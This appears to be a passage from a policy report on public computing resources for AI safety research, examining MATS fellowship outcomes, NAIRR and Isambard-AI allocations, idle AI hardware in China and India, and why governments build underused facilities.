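If 80 per cent of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026 end up in safety work, that will be about 101 people. The programme will have added 38 researchers to the field if half of the 126 would have entered the field anyway, or 76 if only a fifth of the 126 would have. The true number depends on what happens to similar people who don't get in.

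Fellows' guesses about what would have happened without MATS are mixed. In winter 2023–24, when fellows could choose more than one answer, 24 per cent said they might have done alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. In a survey of early alumni that 72 people answered, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This result is hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and more than half of the alumni did not reply.

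MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tries to predict mentors' ratings of fellows from the fellows' applications. The predictions accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in one cohort, and 34 and 26 per cent in the next two. The remaining variation cannot all be attributed to training, because it also includes luck, how well a fellow and mentor got on, and how generous the mentor was. Each cohort in the analysis had fewer than 70 people, all of whom had already passed selection, which makes them more alike and harder to tell apart. Above all, the analysis has no untrained group for comparison, so although it can help MATS choose fellows, it cannot measure what they gained.

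The same records do show that selection is imperfect. MATS (2026) reports that in three cohorts, scores on a commercial coding test predicted admission well but did not predict how mentors later rated the participants.

In summer 2026 mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. A better test would compare the two groups' careers after a few years. The waitlisted people were almost as attractive to mentors, so this would remove much of the effect of selection, as the Italian study did by comparing municipalities on either side of a line. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, perhaps 20 percentage points, but combining several cohorts would make smaller differences detectable. Compute hub operators could make the same comparison using applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

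The alumni survey is more useful on which parts of the programme people valued. Some 72 per cent told MATS that mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, and 82 per cent said the same of the other fellows. Mentors with little time or experience helped less. The findings on mentors fit Waldinger's finding that German students did worse when they lost good supervisors, and the value placed on other fellows suggests that beginners also need one another.

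### Alumni who join frontier companies

MATS's figure of 80 per cent includes both jobs on Anthropic's safety team and jobs at universities, though only the university jobs keep fellows in the independent community. More than 200 MATS alumni work at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR. If half of those 200 worked for the three companies, the independent community would have lost 100 potential members, which is a lot for a field of several hundred.

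In a rough 2025 count of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, about 30 (4.5 per cent) worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The share who had left independent research is at least that high, because the figure excludes people who had joined a safety team, probably a larger group.

The companies have several advantages in recruiting. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. He guessed that a junior engineer at a frontier company might earn $350,000, while FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, had been paying its research scientists at most about $170,000. Some non-profits pay much more, and he thought METR offered more than $300,000 for most roles. Companies also supply many of the mentors, who have three months to see which fellows they would like to hire.

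These moves may be good for AI safety, because the companies' systems need the work most urgently. Some people will also leave later and bring back what they learned. But a training programme or a hub can bring many capable people into the field and still add few independent researchers.

### Work that does need more chips

In the 2022 survey, heavy users of compute worried more than other respondents about having enough in future, and the academics among them worried most. Academics were also more likely than people in industry to tell Gelles and colleagues that their needs had grown faster than their access. One complained that reviewers reject papers for "limited experiments" when the real limit is compute.

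Safety researchers who study very large models are in this position. The largest models that anyone can download have around a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just loading such a model takes a terabyte of memory, or 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Studying what happens inside it takes more, because the researcher has to store intermediate results. Retraining all of it by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 chips, which would use up a full Gateway grant in 50 hours.

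Researchers can sometimes work around a shortage of compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, or by studying a smaller model. But a smaller model may not behave in the way they want to study. For example, the ability to recognise a test may appear only in fairly capable models. Studying how a behaviour arises during training is harder still, because researchers may have to train several versions of a model from scratch on different data, and good supervision cannot make up for a lack of chips in that work.

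Gelles and colleagues point out that heavy users may have chosen subjects that need a lot of compute, and that they would probably be the first to use any new supply. This is another reason to expect a hub to widen the gap between established groups and newcomers. That might be acceptable for safety research, since heavy users are the researchers a lack of compute actually stops.

Newcomers could still benefit in one way, by gaining experience with large shared codebases. Employers told MATS that applicants often lack this experience, and some suggested giving fellows access to computing clusters where they could practise working on a codebase together. A student could learn this more easily on a public machine, with an engineer to review the code, than on a laptop with a few thousand dollars of cloud credit.

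### Access to company models

Studying a company's newest model requires access that only the company can give, however many chips a researcher has. In 2022 Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that the NAIRR, a public compute hub, should help by offering "structured access". This lets outsiders use and examine a model through a controlled connection without downloading it.

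They wanted this in addition to chips and data, but their cost estimates suggest it is better value for many projects. They estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably cost about $24 in query fees, and certainly less than $100. Training one large language model of the time cost about $9.5 million. The same money would have given each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States $500, enough for five such studies each. Queries to the newest models and long tests with AI agents can cost far more, so the ratio is out of date, but examining a model is still much cheaper than building one.

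Under the proposal, the NAIRR would run a platform that connects researchers to models on its own machines and on the developers', and researchers could use their compute grants on either. Through the platform, they could retrain a model for a particular task and, eventually, analyse its inner workings remotely, while the platform monitored for misuse. Anderljung and colleagues expected that persuading companies to take part would be the hardest step. They suggested starting with models built by academics to prove that the system worked, then offering companies payment, strong security and the public trust that comes from outside scrutiny.

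Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, put the plan to the NAIRR Task Force and also recommended that projects asking for more compute face a stricter risk review. This makes sense for a group that wants to train a powerful new model. It could also slow down safety researchers who need a large allocation to study dangerous behaviour, unless the reviewers understand their work.

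GovAI correctly predicted that leading companies would keep their most powerful models private. But the best downloadable models are only months behind, which weakens the case for structured access. A researcher with a general question about how language models deceive people can often use a downloadable model, but needs chips to run it.

Downloadable models don't help researchers find faults in a particular company's product. Outsiders also can't easily study how a safety measure affects everything else the product does. People at frontier companies told MATS that nobody outside can study how to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. An ordinary paid account gives researchers the model's answers but not its inner workings.

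A doctoral student has little power to negotiate better terms with an AI company, but a public hub with thousands of users and a large budget could insist that researchers be free to publish their findings without the company's approval. The hub would then be paying the companies whose models its users were checking, and any company could still refuse to take part.

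## Who has received public compute in the United States and Britain

The American and British programmes have run long enough to leave some records of who applies for free GPU-hours and who gets them. Surveys can't show this, only what safety researchers think they lack. Most of the published figures count projects that were awarded time, which is the lowest of the five rungs.

### NAIRR's first 800 projects

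NAIRR's first 35 projects got computing time in May 2024. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), 27 of them went to machines funded by NSF and eight to machines funded by the department. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reported 350 approved projects by April 2025, out of more than 600 requests. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives a total of more than 600 research teams by spring 2026. NSF put the total at more than 800 research projects when it announced the $35 million operations centre in September 2026.

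These cumulative totals include finished projects. NAIRR projects must use their time within 12 months, so the roughly 300 research projects that Antypas counted in April 2025 should have ended by September 2026. At most about 500 of the 800 could still have been running then.

The hardware behind the projects has changed too. CSET estimated in 2024 that 87.5 per cent of the pilot's original computing power came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a January presentation for applicants, lists five federally funded machines with H100-generation chips. Together they have 1,360 of these chips, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI. NAIRR's total capacity is larger, because it also offers many older chips and some commercial cloud computing.

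CSET noted that many of NAIRR's first machines were existing NSF systems, already close to full with other research. The time NAIRR gave AI projects on those machines probably displaced other scientists' work. NSF's older ACCESS scheme has served more than 2,000 institutions and offers small, quickly approved grants for first projects, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026). ACCESS allocates time on some of the same machines as NAIRR, so some safety researchers could have applied to use the same computer without a NAIRR grant.

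### Who asks for the hours

By early 2025, researchers had asked NAIRR for nearly 100 million GPU-hours. Universities classified as R1, the official category for the most research-intensive American universities, made 69 per cent of the requests, other universities and colleges 22 per cent, and non-profits 5 per cent. These figures appear in *One Year In*, a blog post by OpenMined, a NAIRR partner that makes privacy software. OpenMined takes the GPU-hours from the *NAIRR Pilot Inaugural Annual Meeting Final Report*, published in April 2025, and gives the percentages in its account of the discussions at the meeting that February.

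A hundred million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 chips running for a year. OpenMined calls the number a testament to "massive unmet need", but later in the same post says it suggests that compute is available and data is the real obstacle. The number can't be good evidence for both claims, and it is rather weak evidence for either, because NAIRR charges nothing and, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, sets no upper limit on what a researcher may request. The 600 requests average about 170,000 GPU-hours each, equal to 17 full British Gateway grants, though a few very large requests could account for much of the total.

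Only 30 of the 600 requests, or 5 per cent, came from non-profits, and that count includes non-profits of every kind, including any that work on cancer or crops. Much independent safety research happens at non-profits such as METR and FAR.AI. If NAIRR helped many independent safety researchers in its first year, nearly all of them must have been at universities.

The 69 per cent is harder to interpret because R1 universities employ a large share of the country's AI researchers, so they would dominate the requests even if NAIRR reached everyone equally well. The figure is also a share of requests, not hours, and big universities may ask for more hours each time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* also raises doubts about whether researchers at poorer institutions know how to use such resources.

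OpenMined also reports that most of NAIRR's active users are graduate students. In Waldinger's German records, students needed good supervisors nearby more than anyone else did.

### How NAIRR chooses

Researchers apply to NAIRR with a proposal of under three pages. At least two reviewers read it, a committee matches successful proposals to machines, and applicants hear within three months. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks. The project must relate to AI, and everyone on the team has to work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, though most machines are open to non-citizens. Safety researchers who have no institution, or who work only through a British one, therefore can't apply.

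The rules favour teams that are already prepared. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to apply only if they can start using the machine immediately. Reviewers look at the team's experience, and a common failing they list is not showing that the team can work at the scale it requests. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting GPU-hours, but it could also widen the gap between experienced groups and beginners, as Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies.

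Beginners can now apply to NAIRR for a start-up grant of up to three months on a single machine. The application is a form with an optional one-page attachment, and reviewers answer within two weeks. A doctoral student can use the time to get her code running and measure how many hours one experiment takes, then include those measurements in a full request. She can also find problems before the larger grant starts, though the start-up grant does not guarantee that she will receive one.

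NAIRR's publication rule is good for independence. According to Columbia University's guide for its staff, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, all results must be "open and publishable", and teams should release what they make as far as possible. A company that donates chips therefore can't ask for the findings to stay private. The rule could be awkward for a researcher who finds an easy way to make a model help with a cyberattack, but "as far as possible" presumably leaves room to hold back the details.

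NAIRR's matching committee has a potential conflict of interest. It includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources, and in January 2026 those included OpenAI and Anthropic. If a researcher asks for credits to show that a company's model deceives its users, that company's representative sits on the committee that decides what she gets. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the other partners, but those machines can't run a company's private model, so she can't use this protection. This doesn't mean that any company has used its seat to influence such a decision.

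Companies supply a large share of the programme's resources. Antypas counted 266 projects using government resources and 172 using industry ones at the end of March 2025, and some used both. Companies can also stop contributing. Dahan and colleagues list the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", so a group whose experiments relied on one of those clouds would have had to move.

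### How many of the projects concern AI safety

Safety was prominent when NAIRR began. In 2024 CSET described the pilot as particularly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The call for proposals that opened in May 2024 listed research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" first among five subject areas, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). By January 2026 NAIRR had six focus areas, and the list no longer included the word "safety". One area combined AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust".

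A project on deceptive models still fits that area, but so does a chemist's new method for designing catalysts. An evaluator therefore can't count safety projects by counting awards in the area and has to read what each project does. NAIRR makes this possible by publishing each project leader's name and information about the award, though a full count would mean reading more than 800 entries.

The number of projects that count as AI safety depends heavily on the rule the evaluator picks. A narrow rule would include only projects that mainly study how a general-purpose AI model might behave in ways its developers did not intend, including under attack, or how such a model works internally. A broad rule would add work on robustness, privacy and fairness, which NSF usually groups together as trustworthy AI. Neither rule would include a project that uses AI to diagnose a disease, even if the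 diagnosis has to be very reliable.

The most useful small sample comes from the University of Utah, because it lists local awards rather than selected highlights. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) names five full research projects. One project, on detecting misalignment in language models, meets the narrow rule. Another, which tests whether compressed language models remain accurate, robust and unbiased, meets only the broad rule. The other three concern simulations, blood disorders and sensor networks.

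| Sample | Projects | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's titled research awards, June 2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| NSF's showcase at two years | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Antypas's highlights, April 2025 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The lower two rows are much less reliable because NSF chose those projects to make a good impression. They also overlap with other rows. Utah's work on compressed models appears among Antypas's highlights, and a project on crop pests appears in both of NSF's selections. Even the Utah figure, one project in five, would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent if the five were a random draw from the national list.

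The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* reviewed a larger and older sample, drawn at random from grants that NSF's computing directorate made between 2018 and 2022. It estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the directorate's annual AI funding went to trustworthy AI in the broad sense. NAIRR's share could be higher because it gave safety priority at the start and language models have since made the subject popular. But NAIRR also serves doctors and agricultural scientists who only use AI as a tool, which could lower its share.

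If the old NSF share is the lower bound and Utah's is the upper bound, 10 to 40 per cent of the 800 projects, or 80 to 320, meet the broad rule. In Utah, half of the projects that met the broad rule also met the narrow one. If that holds nationally, 5 to 20 per cent, or 40 to 160 projects, meet the narrow rule. These are rough guesses, and a week of reading the public list would improve them.

Even 40 projects would be a lot for a field with about 600 full-time technical researchers worldwide. But that head count covers organisations known for safety work, while a NAIRR project may be one professor and two students working on it part-time. Some of them may belong to an independent safety community that the head count missed. Others will write one paper on robustness to fit a call for proposals and then return to computer vision, and allocation records don't distinguish between the two groups.

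A field's share of projects can differ from its share of GPU-hours, because a safety team that tests a small downloaded model and a team that trains a large climate model each count as one project.

### Isambard-AI's first year

Britain has put most of its public AI capacity into a single machine, Isambard-AI. In its first year it supported around 1,000 projects with more than 4,000 users, and every call for access was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs across the UK*. The machine cost £225 million, which is £45 million a year if it lasts five years, or about £45,000 per project, excluding electricity and staff.

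Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could deliver at most 47.7 million GPU-hours in a year, so the average project can't have received more than about 48,000. The real average must be lower, because no supercomputer runs every chip all the time. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund also have dedicated access to the machine, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

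Grants differ so much in size that an average leaves out a lot. The table compares the Gateway maximum, the smallest Innovator grant and, for scale, a very large award of 1.4 million GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Period | Chips running without pause | Number that would fill Isambard-AI for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 months | 4.6 | 4,772 |
| 50,000 | 6 months | 11 | 954 |
| 1.4 million | 6 months | 320 | 34 |

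An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours equals 140 full Gateway grants. It would let a safety group repeatedly retrain a trillion-parameter model on 200 chips, whereas a Gateway grant covers only 50 hours of that work. The award would use 6 per cent of the machine for half a year. A government that wants outsiders to study the largest models therefore has to make a few very large grants and accept fewer users than it could support with small ones.

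It is not clear from what the university has published how much of Isambard-AI's time went to safety. Its anniversary article lists five kinds of achievement, one of which is to "strengthen the safety and security of next generation AI systems". The other four concern dementia, British languages, air pollution and a group of other diseases. The article does not break down projects or hours by subject, so the list does not show that safety received 20 per cent of the machine's time.

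The criteria for access don't obviously favour safety research. The University of Bristol writes that AIRR allocates time by merit, impact and fit with national priorities, "from healthcare to climate science". The machine's listed uses include work on AI agents that resist manipulation, so such projects can receive time. But a panel comparing a better test for AI deception with a treatment for heart disease may well find the treatment easier to defend as a benefit to the UK.

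The Sovereign AI programme gives the start-ups access to chips and help from the Bristol centre's experts in making their code run efficiently at scale. Safety groups would probably value that help as much as the chips.

### Why a long queue is weak evidence

Supporters of public compute often point to oversubscription, which does answer the criticism that nobody wants these machines. Researchers clearly want to use Isambard-AI. But people want almost anything valuable that is free, so oversubscription shows little beyond that demand.

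In the United States, the average NAIRR request is for about 170,000 GPU-hours, which is worth $170,000 even if old chips bring the market price down to $1 an hour. The proposal is under three pages, and by April 2025 NAIRR had approved a little over half of its requests. A professor with only a mild interest therefore has good reason to apply, and probably to ask for more than she needs, since the committee may trim the amount. If she would have paid only $5,000 of her own grant money for the same work, her demand is far smaller than her request.

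Oversubscription figures also combine applicants from every subject, so they can rise without any growth in the AI safety community. For example, a hub with room for 100 projects might receive applications from 200 groups in its first year and 400 in its second, with the same 15 AI safety groups applying both times. If reviewers picked at random, the number of safety projects would fall from about seven to about four.

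The queue could just as easily get shorter while the safety community grew, for example if a hub attracted ten new safety groups in a year when interest from biologists fell.

To learn from the applications, an evaluator would need to know how many safety groups applied for the first time, how many applied again, and what rejected groups did next. Both hubs must have at least the first two figures in their application records, since applicants have to give their names.

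### What NSF planned to evaluate

NAIRR asks its projects for a short update after one month, another after six, and a final report. These reports cover hours used and early publications reasonably well, but they can't show whether a student who used the compute is still in independent safety research three years later, because reporting ends with the project.

Even usage is hard to judge from published figures. Antypas reported that 80 per cent of partners' resources were "engaged and being utilized", but this seems to count offers that somebody had taken up rather than utilisation, the share of available hours a machine spends on users' work.

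In May 2025 NSF announced a plan to evaluate the pilot, if resources allowed, during the financial year that ended in September 2026. NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposed to examine one of three subjects: safe, secure and trustworthy AI; human health; or environment and infrastructure. Within that subject, the evaluators would ask either what lessons the pilot held for a full-scale NAIRR or what early outcomes and breakthroughs it had produced. The evaluation might therefore have left out safety, and even if it covered safety, it might have studied how the programme ran and not what it achieved.

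The proposed methods were interviews, document review and descriptive statistics, using project data, recordings of the annual meeting and reports from a group that studies users' experience. Interviews could reveal why a safety team gave up halfway, which a database would probably not record. But the plan included no comparison with people who didn't get a grant, so it could not measure NAIRR's effect on careers.

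In the same document, NSF suggests similar studies for other programmes. One would survey rejected applicants to an undergraduate research programme to estimate unmet demand. Another would examine whether the mentoring that NSF-funded postdoctoral researchers receive is linked to the jobs they take. Either approach would be more useful for NAIRR than another set of success stories.

When NSF announced the operations centre in September 2026, it cited the numbers of projects, students and partners as evidence of the pilot's value, but no findings from an evaluation. *NAIRR at 2 years* promises "measurable outcomes" but mainly reports totals and describes five selected projects. In public, NSF supported its decision to make the programme permanent with this kind of evidence.

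A better study is possible with data NAIRR already has. By April 2025 it had approved 350 requests and had either rejected or not yet decided on about 250. If 10 to 40 per cent of both groups concerned safety in the broad sense, an evaluator could follow 35 to 140 safety applicants who were approved and 25 to 100 who were not. She could then reliably detect a difference in the share still doing safety research only if it was at least 18 percentage points with the largest samples, or 37 with the smallest. As with MATS's waiting list, the fairest comparison would use applicants from several years who narrowly missed approval.

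Attendance at meetings is the closest thing to evidence for the top rung, a community that outlasts the subsidy. The NAIRR pilot's first annual meeting drew 378 people from 47 states, according to Internet2's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting Recap* (2025), and more than 600 came to the second in March 2026. NAIRR has also put project leaders on a shared mailing list to encourage a community. This is more contact than a remote computing service alone would create. Still, attendees include biologists, teachers, officials and companies with products to offer, and safety researchers could attend both meetings without meeting anyone who could check their results.

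According to OpenMined, David Bau, who studies the inner workings of language models, told the first meeting that NAIRR should be the foundation of a research ecosystem, not "a shopping bag for GPUs".

### Paying for people

NSF's newest spending partly provides what Bau asked for. The operations centre will build a single website where researchers can find and request everything NAIRR offers, and will provide documentation, training and help with problems. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*, adds that it will set up a user forum and look for what stops people from using the service fully. Researchers seem to want this support. Antypas found a "significant appetite" for training after the first year, and by June 2025 more than 800 people had attended a webinar on how to write a NAIRR request.

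However, learning to fill in the request is very different from learning to do safety research. The centre can show a student how to split a model across 16 chips, but it is much less likely to tell her that her test for deception measures something else. Nothing in the published plans suggests that it will employ people to give that kind of advice.

The regional hubs are a bolder change because NSF will not pay for their machines. Under NSF's *State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), universities in a state or region form a consortium and raise the money for computing from state governments, companies and donors. NSF then pays for engineers, training and coordination through about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years. These rules make it difficult for a hub to repeat the problem of the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machinery without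 Soviet teachers.

The awards are modest. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year with overheads, the largest award would pay for 12 engineers and the smallest for four, with nothing left for teachers or coordination. Each hub may serve a whole state. Its engineers could help a few safety groups get past their first failed runs, but other science departments would also be asking for their help.

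The rules may also favour places that already have substantial resources. A consortium has to show that it has computing resources or is acquiring them. In Utah, for instance, the state, its main university, a family foundation and two technology companies have a $50 million partnership to build a machine with 264 Nvidia H200 chips. The university's computing centre already has 45 staff, students and interns. A state with neither donors nor a large computing centre can apply for a planning grant, but it will start well behind. The Italian results suggest that funding well-resourced places may be the efficient choice, but it does little for researchers who have nobody nearby to ask for help.

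The programme's three main goals are access to compute, faster scientific discovery with AI, and a workforce trained to use AI for science. AI safety is not among them. NSF encourages hubs to employ students, and describes the result as "a pipeline of expertise from universities into industry". That is a reasonable aim for most sciences, but the independent safety community would lose the students who moved into industry.

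A safety group could still benefit if its university included AI safety in a regional proposal, and the engineers' skills would be as useful to it as to a chemistry department. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026. Each university may join only one proposal, and NSF will fund only one hub in each state or region, so a safety group whose consortium leaves out AI safety can't join a rival bid.

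## Where public AI hardware has stood idle, and why

Isambard-AI has more applicants than it can serve, but China and India have thousands of AI chips that hardly anyone uses. Better training and supervision would help only if those chips are idle for lack of skilled users. Chips also stand idle because they are the wrong type, too expensive, in the wrong location or not yet installed.

### How a fully booked machine can be partly idle

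Every supercomputer has a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and records when each job starts and stops. Operators usually calculate utilisation from these records, dividing the GPU-hours that jobs occupied by the GPU-hours available.

A hypothetical machine with 1,000 chips is available for 700,000 GPU-hours in a month, after 20,000 hours of maintenance. Its managers grant all 700,000 hours to projects, so it is fully allocated. Some teams spend the month getting their code to work, and the projects run jobs for only 525,000 hours. The scheduler records the chips as busy for all of those hours, so utilisation is 75 per cent. But 75,000 of the hours go to jobs that crash before saving anything, and for another 100,000, reserved chips sit idle while users edit their code. That leaves 350,000 hours of useful work, half of what was available.

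Sensors on the chips can detect some of this waste, because they record whether a chip is calculating and how hard. But a low speed reading doesn't mean that the machine lacks users, since even a well-run training job often achieves less than half of a chip's theoretical speed. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

No operator can reach 100 per cent utilisation either. When a job needs 200 chips at once, the scheduler has to leave free chips idle until 200 are available. Managers can make up for unused grants of computing time by promising more hours than the machine has, as airlines overbook flights, but then the teams that are ready wait longer.

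### China's local data centres

China has the most hardware reported to be idle. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme encouraged companies and local governments to build data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap and the climate is cool, to serve the crowded east. By 2024 the programme had 633 large data centres in operation, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Some of the western ones were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, against an official goal of more than 60 per cent. It is unclear from the article whether these figures measure racks filled, chips rented or chips running.

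Chinese local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 were operating by early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. It also reports that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was unused. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) gives the same figure, but both articles took it from MIT Technology Review, which took it from Chinese news outlets. The figure is therefore a single estimate, and "up to" makes it an upper limit.

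A Chinese government research centre reported an even lower utilisation rate, below 5 per cent. *Tech war* (2024), an article in The Star about a glut of AI data centres, quotes this rate. But the figure covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, so it doesn't show how much the AI chips are used.

The government's reaction is better evidence that the problem is real. In July 2025 the state planning agency was reviewing data centres nationwide, after thousands of centres backed by local governments had caused a glut, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). Officials were also planning a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus. They have since told cities not to build new large data centres where existing ones are less than 50 per cent used.

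Location explains part of the surplus. Many remote sites lack the fibre-optic cables to move large amounts of data quickly. A company can train a model in Gansu, but it wants to run the finished model near its customers, who expect immediate answers. Data Center Dynamics' *Half of all China's regional data center capacity isn't in use* reports that centres in secondary cities were half empty while demand in the coastal hubs exceeded supply.

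The chips also don't match what developers want. Because of restrictions on buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, many centres use a mixture of Chinese designs with different software. In November 2025 the government began paying up to half the electricity bills of data centres that use domestic chips. Yet despite the idle machines, Chinese AI developers are still so short of computing power that they may rent India's spare capacity, according to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026.

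A lack of skills was also a problem, mostly among the people running the centres. Chinese investigations found that operators lacked the skills for complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*, and The Strategist also mentions trouble attracting skilled workers to remote sites. This resembles the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machinery without Soviet teachers. These reports are much weaker evidence that researchers had access to good machines and couldn't use them.

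Some of this hardware may be used later. A commentary in Sixth Tone compares it to "dark fibre", the cable that telecoms companies laid during the internet boom, which sat unused but later proved valuable. It also mentions a centre in Zhengzhou that reportedly gives local firms free computing vouchers. But AI chips fall far behind within about five years, while cable buried in 2000 still worked well in 2015.

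### India's subsidised chips

India has published more detailed numbers, which come closer to measuring a public scheme for researchers. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion), doesn't own most of its chips. Private cloud companies install them, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users.

The most informative count comes from a letter IndiaAI sent to those companies. The Economic Times reported the letter's contents, and veda.ng, a personal website, compares them with parliamentary records.

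| Stage | GPUs | Share of those committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by cloud companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Used | 7,418 | 22% |

So 5,220 chips, or 41 per cent of those assigned, had an approved user who wasn't using them. A government that published only the number of assigned chips would have overstated use by 70 per cent.

Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) gives 15,114 GPUs "in use" out of about 40,000, with just over 300 users. That figure may be a count of assigned chips rather than chips in use, because it works out to 38 per cent, exactly the share that IndiaAI had assigned.

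The government's total is harder to interpret. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that the mission had supported 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). All 33,099 committed chips could deliver that in under twelve days. But the start-up Sarvam AI alone reportedly got 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months, or nearly 18 million GPU-hours. Either the total leaves out the largest deals or one of the figures is wrong. The total also counts hours approved, not hours used.

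Some of the IndiaAI Mission's chips arrived late. By about mid-2025, cloud companies had installed roughly half of the 34,333 GPUs approved in the first two rounds, judging by Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow installation and approval and to users' lack of money.

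India differs most clearly from Britain and the United States on price. The government reportedly pays about 40 per cent and the user pays the rest. In May 2025 the mission published a price of ₹134 an hour for a one-month H100 rental. At that price, the user's share for 10,000 GPU-hours would be about $8,400, which many Indian university groups would struggle to find, however skilled they were. A British researcher with a full Gateway grant pays nothing for the same hours.

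The rules also exclude some of the people who might benefit most. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning at least five papers with five or more citations each, or an equivalent record, which most new doctoral students don't have. Each month, the mission automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, but a committee has to review anything larger. Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) adds that founders faced uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on some rentals for retraining models.

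Indian companies outside the scheme, by contrast, complain of a shortage. In Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), founders and investors describe waits of three to four months for GPUs. Less than two weeks earlier, a senior official had told the same newspaper that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the idle chips are tied to a scheme that established companies can't or don't want to join. Rhodium Group puts more weight on weak demand across India as a whole. That is hard to reconcile with the queues, though a few companies waiting for GPUs don't prove that national demand is strong.

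The government has responded by letting the cloud companies sell spare capacity abroad and by ordering more chips. It plans to buy five years of computing time on 10,000 new GPUs in advance and hand it out as people apply. At the average price in earlier rounds, about ₹115 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $530 million, nearly half the mission's budget. Until now the companies have carried most of the cost of idle chips, and by February 2026 IndiaAI had received only about 4 per cent of its five-year budget. Because the government would buy the new computing time in advance, taxpayers would pay for any hours that go unused.

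The mission allots about 0.2 per cent of its budget to "Safe and Trusted AI" work, so even a fully used compute pool would not necessarily support many safety researchers.

### Europe's missing figures

EuroHPC, the partnership through which the European Union and its member states buy and share supercomputers, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. It is adding AI Factories, which combine AI supercomputers with support for researchers and companies. Nagar and Eaves report plans for 15 factories by 2026, with nine new machines that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. Researchers can use the machines for free, and so can companies that agree to publish their results.

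Nobody seems to have published separate counts of chips assigned and chips used for EuroHPC, as exist for India. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticised European AI policy for poor coordination with national governments and unsystematic monitoring of investment. These criticisms make the lack of reports about idle machines poor evidence that the machines are busy, but they are not evidence that any are idle.

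Low use of an AI Factory in its first year could easily be due to start-up delay, because engineers have to test the new machine and users have to move their software to it. An evaluator would learn more from the second and third years, and from comparing researchers' use with companies' use, because a machine full of company work would add little to independent research.

### Why governments build without demand

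In *White elephants* (2005), the economists James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik argued that politicians build projects that cost more than they are worth because the waste itself can win votes. A simpler explanation is that politicians misjudge demand or like opening ceremonies.

Suppose a computing centre costs 10 a year to run, brings its region 6 in wages and contracts, and is otherwise useless. The region pays 1 of the 10, and the rest of the country pays 9. A politician who depends on that region will keep the centre open, since the region gains 5. A rival whose supporters live elsewhere will close it, since they get nothing for their money. People in the region know this and have a strong reason to vote for the first politician.

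Now suppose the centre also does research worth 20 to the rest of the country. The rival would keep it open too, so the region's voters could choose either candidate without losing it. The useful centre is better for everyone but gives the first politician no advantage at the election. Simplifying the model a little, the politician prefers the wasteful project when:

increase in chance of re-election × value of holding office > loss from giving up the useful project

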